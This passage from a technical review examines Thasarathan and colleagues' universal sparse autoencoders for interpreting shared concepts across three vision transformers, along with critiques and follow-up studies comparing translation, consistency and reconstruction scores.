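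The amount of computation depends on the number of combinations. If each model has 100 concepts, two models give 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs to score, three give a million triples, and four give 100 million sets of four. With n concepts in each of D models, there are nᴰ combinations, so each added model multiplies the work by n.

Kowal and colleagues reduced the work with two filters. The first kept only the most important 15% of each model's concepts. In the example, that leaves 15 concepts per model and 50,625 sets of four, but a fifth model would still multiply the total by 15. This filter also discards any concept that the models share but barely use. The second filter scored pairs of concepts and dropped every concept whose overlap was too low in all its pairs, then did the same with triples. It loses no good matches, because adding a concept to a set can never raise R. Kowal and colleagues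 still list the heavy computation needed to match many models as a limitation.

The search found 40 sets of four matching concepts. Some track objects, even though only one of the models was trained to do so. The average overlap in the 40 sets was 17.1%, compared with 0.6% across all possible sets, and the paper presents the difference as a sign that the matches are meaningful. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search kept only sets with an overlap above 15%, so the average was bound to be far higher than 0.6%. A better test would have shifted the concepts' positions at random and counted how many sets still passed 15%. The example videos are more convincing, though they are only a selection.

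The number of comparisons doesn't have to grow exponentially either. Researchers could choose one reference model and match each of the others to it. With four models and 100 concepts each, that takes 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 comparisons instead of 100 million. But this shortcut misses any concept that the reference model lacks, and two concepts that match the same reference concept may not match each other well.

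Thasarathan and colleagues also object that matching identifies which concepts correspond but doesn't provide a way to translate one model's activations into another's. A faster search wouldn't solve this problem. If "yellow" is active at strength 3 in model A, its match in model B might be active in the same places but at quite different strengths, and the list of matches has no rule for converting between them.

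## Universal sparse autoencoders and the current research focus

A universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) provides the conversion rule that matching lacks. Thasarathan and colleagues give each model its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one list of concepts. If entry 12 represents "yellow" for one model, training pushes it to represent "yellow" for the others too. Each decoder has its own pattern for turning "yellow" back into its model's activations.

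The paper applies the method to three vision transformers, which process an image patch by patch. ViT learned to classify labeled photographs from ImageNet, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels.

### One training step

Each step has five parts:

1. The software picks one of the three models at random, say SigLIP.
2. SigLIP's encoder turns a batch of SigLIP's activations into a sparse code Z, as in an ordinary SAE.
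3. All three decoders try to rebuild their own model's activations for the same images from that one code: Â⁽ʲ⁾ = ZD⁽ʲ⁾, where j stands for each model in turn.
4. The software adds up the three errors: loss = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − ZD⁽ʲ⁾‖.
5. It updates only SigLIP's encoder and decoder.

Suppose model A is the four-neuron layer from the lemon example, and model B has three neurons, with the pattern (2, 0, 1) for "yellow" and (0, 1, 1) for "curves". The code "yellow 3, curves 1" decodes to (4, 4, 2, 2) in A and (6, 1, 4) in B. If the true activations are (4, 4, 2, 2) in A and (6, 1, 3) in B, the errors are 0 and 1, so the loss is 1. The formula measures each error as the square root of the summed squared differences, but in the experiments the authors used absolute differences, which they found made training smoother and the concepts easier to interpret.

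The procedure is a compromise between running every encoder at every step, which would take too much memory and computation, and training on one random pair of models at a time, which converged slowly. Although the paper doesn't discuss this, each decoder trains just as it would in an ordinary SAE, provided the software clears old gradients between steps, as is standard. SigLIP's decoder, for example, affects only the part of the loss that measures error on SigLIP's own activations, and it is updated only when SigLIP's encoder has produced the code. Only the encoders are pushed to share concepts, because they have to produce codes that the other models' decoders can use.

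The dictionary has 6,144 entries, eight times the 768 activations per patch in the widest model. Since one code must describe the same patch in all three models, Thasarathan and colleagues resampled DINOv2's patches to the 16×16-pixel grid of the other two. They also rescaled each model's activations so that models with larger values would not dominate the loss. Training took about three days on a single graphics card.

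### How well one code describes three models

The R² scores below are for encoding and decoding within the same model. The USAE's training images all came from ImageNet, so the texture and face photographs test whether it works on other kinds of images.

| | DINOv2 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAE, ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Separate SAE for each model (approximate) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
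| USAE, textures | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| USAE, celebrity faces | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Sharing a code lowers DINOv2's score very little and the other two models' scores by about 0.1. When the code comes from a different model, the scores are much lower, between 0.25 and 0.45, which means that more than half of the variation in the activations is not reconstructed. Still, all the scores are above 0, so every model's code carries some information about the other models' activations, even on images that the USAE never trained on.

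Some individual concepts also carry over to new images. An entry that fires on animals' lower jaws in ImageNet fires on human jaws in the face photographs, and a checkerboard entry fires on tiles as well as on crossword puzzles.

### Counting universal concepts

A concept "fires" on a patch when its strength in the code is above a threshold. To measure how evenly a concept's firings are spread over the models, Thasarathan and colleagues use firing entropy:

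FE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three models' shares of the firings. With equal firing in all three models, each share is 1/3 and FE is 1. With equal firing in two models and none in the third, FE is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. A concept that fires in only one model scores 0.

More than 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts score the maximum of 1. A second group peaks at about 0.6, and few concepts score below 0.2. The authors interpret the second peak as concepts that favor two of the models, which fits because a concept that fires equally in two models and never in the third scores 0.63. But a concept with 77% of its firings in one model and 11.5% in each of the others scores 0.64, so some concepts in this peak could belong mostly to a single model.

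Entropy also doesn't measure where a concept fires. A concept could fire 1,000 times in each model, never on the same patch, and still score 1. So Thasarathan and hisRcolleagues also count co-fires, which are patches where the concept fires in all three models, and divide that count by the concept's total firings in each model. This proportion is 50% to 80% for roughly the 100 most important concepts and declines gradually for less important ones.

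Over the top 1,000 concepts, the average proportion is 0.34 for SigLIP, 0.33 for ViT and 0.27 for DINOv2. The authors suggest that SigLIP and ViT therefore share more concepts with each other. The measure doesn't support this, because a patch counts as a co-fire only if the concept fires in all three models. Suppose a concept has 40 co-fires, and fires 50 times in ViT and 100 times in DINOv2. Its proportion is 0.8 for ViT but 0.4 for DINOv2, only because it fires more often in DINOv2. To find out which two models share the most concepts, the authors would have to count co-fires for each pair.

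### Are the most universal concepts the most important?

The paper's most striking claim is that universal concepts are also the important ones. Its measure of importance is a concept's contribution to the reconstruction:

energy = ‖(average activation of the concept) × (its pattern)‖².

The correlation between energy and the number of co-fires is 0.63 across all concepts, and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 co-fires.

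However, co-firing and energy both rise with how often a concept fires. Suppose the models fire independently, and one concept fires on 1% of patches in every model and another on 10%, with the same strength and equally long patterns. In a million patches, the rare concept will co-fire about once (0.01³ × 1,000,000) and the common one about 1,000 times. The common concept's average activation is ten times higher, so its energy is 100 times higher. Across many such concepts, co-firing and energy would correlate strongly even though the models agreed only by chance.

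Real agreement surely accounts for some of the result. If the common concept fired independently in each model, only 1% of its firings in any one model would be co-fires, far below the 50% to 80% the authors found for the top concepts. But a concept that fires on three-quarters of all patches would reach 56% by chance. Comparing each concept's co-fires with the number expected from its firing rates would distinguish real agreement from chance, but the authors don't report that comparison.

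The training loss also favors shared concepts. Suppose the code for a SigLIP patch has room for one more concept. Concept P would reduce the error by 1 in each of the three models, and concept Q would reduce it by 2 in SigLIP alone. The loss favors P because it reduces the total error by 3 rather than 2, although Q describes SigLIP better. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that universal training selects for concepts that all the models represent well. The number of universal concepts in the dictionary is therefore not an estimate of how much the models have in common.

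Tests on synthetic data, where researchers know which concepts are shared, offer some reassurance that favoring shared concepts does not mean inventing them. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, found that a loss that rewards translation between models recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, tested a different alignment term, meant for concepts shared by images and text. It raised the accuracy of recovering shared concepts from 0.29 to 0.52 when those concepts had the same form in both, and made no difference when they didn't. Neither test used the exact USAE training procedure.

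### Concepts found only with, or only in, one model

Thasarathan and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on each model to see whether joint training changes the concepts. They paired its dictionary entries with the USAE's and counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. 38% of ViT's concepts had a match, compared with 26% of DINOv2's and 23% of SigLIP's. Random entries produced no matches. Similarity was higher among the 1,000 concepts that co-fire most, averaging 0.65 for DINOv2.

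Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds concepts that may not emerge in separate training. That is possible, but ordinary SAEs differ from one run to the next even on the same model, as Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. A 38% match between a separate SAE for ViT and the USAE would be strong evidence for the conclusion if two separate SAEs for ViT matched each other on 90% of their concepts, but almost no evidence if they matched on only 40%. The missing control is a second SAE for each model, trained from a different random start.

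The USAE also has concepts that fire almost exclusively in one model. DINOv2's concern geometry and depth: lines converging toward a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, the corners and top faces of boxes, and the brims of domes. SigLIP's connect things with writing. One fires on star shapes and on the word "star", and another on musical instruments and printed notes. Both sets make sense given the models' training, which rewards DINOv2 for consistency between different views and crops of an image and SigLIP for matching images with text.

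Other evidence confirms that DINOv2 represents depth. Fel and colleagues extracted 32,000 concepts from it and found that depth estimation relies on three families of visual cues. But they studied only DINOv2, so their work doesn't show that ViT and SigLIP lack such concepts. The USAE doesn't quite show this either. An entry might be inactive for SigLIP because SigLIP lacks the concept, or because the USAE's encoder for SigLIP never learned to use that entry. Training a simple classifier to detect, say, converging lines from SigLIP's activations would help determine which explanation is correct.

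### Drawing the same concept for each model

Because a concept has the same entry number in every model, it is possible to compare how each model represents it. The paper's technique for this, coordinated activation maximization, runs MACO separately for each model to increase that entry's activation through the model's encoder.

For simple concepts such as curves, DINOv2's pictures show the pattern at a larger scale than the other models' pictures do. The entry for "brown grass" fires on grass in photographs, but some models' pictures for it also include birds. Animals apparently affect that concept too, which would not have been clear from the photographs alone. These are selected examples, and the authors did not test whether the pictures help people predict what a model will do, a test Fel's group had run for MACO.

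### Tests by other researchers

Two later papers retrained USAEs on the same three kinds of model. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) obtained an average same-model R² of 0.61, close to the original 0.66, but a cross-model R² of only 0.20. The low cross-model score may reflect Zhu and Luo's training settings more than a limit of the approach, since Dhimoila and colleagues reached 0.47 with their own autoencoder, trained only on reconstruction and translation.

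Dhimoila and colleagues, including Fel, who also co-wrote the USAE paper, distinguish translation from concept consistency, which clarifies what a USAE achieves. Translation means that a code from one model decodes correctly into another's activations. Concept consistency means that the two models' encoders produce the same code for the same input. Translation doesn't guarantee consistency. With the larger dictionary that also has an entry for "yellow curve", one encoder might activate "yellow" and "curves" for the lemon patch, and another only "yellow curve". Every decoder could rebuild the patch correctly from either code, so translation would be perfect even though the two codes had no concept in common.

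This happens in practice. On their benchmark, the USAE scored 0.731 for translation but only 0.435 for consistency. They then trained a "coupled" SAE with an added penalty for differences between the models' codes. It scored about the same for translation (0.732) and much higher for consistency (0.795). The scores are also somewhat related to what people see. In an experiment, participants looked at the images that most activated a concept in one model and tried to pick out the corresponding set from another. Their odds of choosing correctly were 1.5 times as high for well-aligned concepts as for poorly aligned ones.

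An earlier comparison by Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, is much less favorable to USAEs. They used different inputs, with images and captions processed by CLIP, which links pictures with text, and images processed by DINO. They collected the labels of the 50 images that most activated each concept in each model, then measured how much the labels overlapped. The USAE scored 0.22 and SPARC 0.80. Only 45% of the USAE's concepts were ever active in all three streams of data.

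SPARC makes concepts consistent across models by adding up the scores that all the encoders give each concept and keeping the concepts with the highest totals for every model. Suppose one model's encoder scores "yellow" at 3 and "curves" at 2, and another's scores them at 0 and 2. If only one concept can be active, SPARC picks "curves" for both models, because its total is 4 against 3. This rule itself raises the overlap score. If a concept is active on only 60 test images, each model's top 50 must come from the same 60, so any two models have at least 40 in common.

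The rule also means SPARC needs every model's activations to choose the code for any one of them, which might hide weaknesses in the individual encoders. Dhimoila and colleagues found such a weakness in crosscoders, a related method that adds the encoders' codes together. A crosscoder's consistency score was 0.794 with the combined code, but 0 when each encoder was used alone. They didn't test SPARC this way.

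The USAE in the SPARC comparison may also not have been working properly. Its R² for DINO's own activations was 0.11, whereas the original paper reports 0.77 for DINOv2. Adding text or using poor settings might explain the gap. Thasarathan and colleagues had warned that their method becomes sensitive to training settings as the number of models grows, and they had to search for a combination that worked.

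Zhu and Luo object that the USAE design aligns only the entry numbers, because each model still has its own pattern for every concept. Their alternative has one dictionary of patterns shared by all the models, plus a private dictionary for each. They compare the shared dictionary's R² of 0.54 with the USAE's cross-model 0.20, but the two figures come from different tasks. The 0.54 comes from encoding a model's own activations and rebuilding them with the shared patterns alone, while the 0.20 comes from rebuilding one model's activations from another model's code, which is much harder. A practical advantage of their design is that they could add CLIP later without retraining the shared dictionary.

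Other researchers have begun to use the approach. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg*, a 2025 paper on federated learning, uses a USAE with 2,048 concepts to compare two models, one trained on evenly distributed data and one on uneven data. It translates activations from one model to the other and tests whether the second model's classifier can still use them. *SharedSAE* (2026) applies the idea of a single dictionary to language models.

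### Whether a concept is a direction

Every method in this family represents a concept in a model as a single pattern, or direction, that can be present at any strength. Fel and colleagues, including Kowal, question this for DINOv2. They propose that an image patch's activations are a sum of several mixtures, each a point among a few landmarks. A patch of rabbit fur might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colors and "fluffy" among textures.

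The shares in a mixture add up to 1, which limits how brown a patch can be. A USAE has no such limit, and doubling the strength of "brown" doubles its contribution. If the proposal is right, a concept is a bounded region near a landmark, and a list of strengths describes it only approximately. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence, including the way transformers compute, since each attention head outputs a weighted average and the model adds the heads' outputs together.

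### Current focus and the question of risk

Thasarathan's most recent published work is on universal concepts. A search for papers since June 2025, though not exhaustive, found nothing newer than the USAE paper. That paper covers only the last layer of each model and leaves other layers for future work. The researchers also could not make sense of a small percentage of the concepts, perhaps because those entries still mix several concepts.

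Thasarathan and four co-authors argue in the paper that studying models one at a time leaves "risk management unmanageable" as the number of capable models grows. They write that understanding what models share would make it easier to reduce risks, design robust models and comply with regulations. In practice, an auditor could interpret 6,144 shared concepts once instead of interpreting a separate dictionary for every model.

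The paper has no experiment on risk or regulation, so this remains a motivation for the work. The saving also depends on each entry meaning the same thing in every model, and Dhimoila and colleagues found USAEs weakest on this point. If a dangerous behavior came from a concept that only one model has, a training loss that favors shared concepts would make that concept easier to miss.

These are the views of all five authors. Searches turned up no personal statement by Thasarathan on AI risk or governance.
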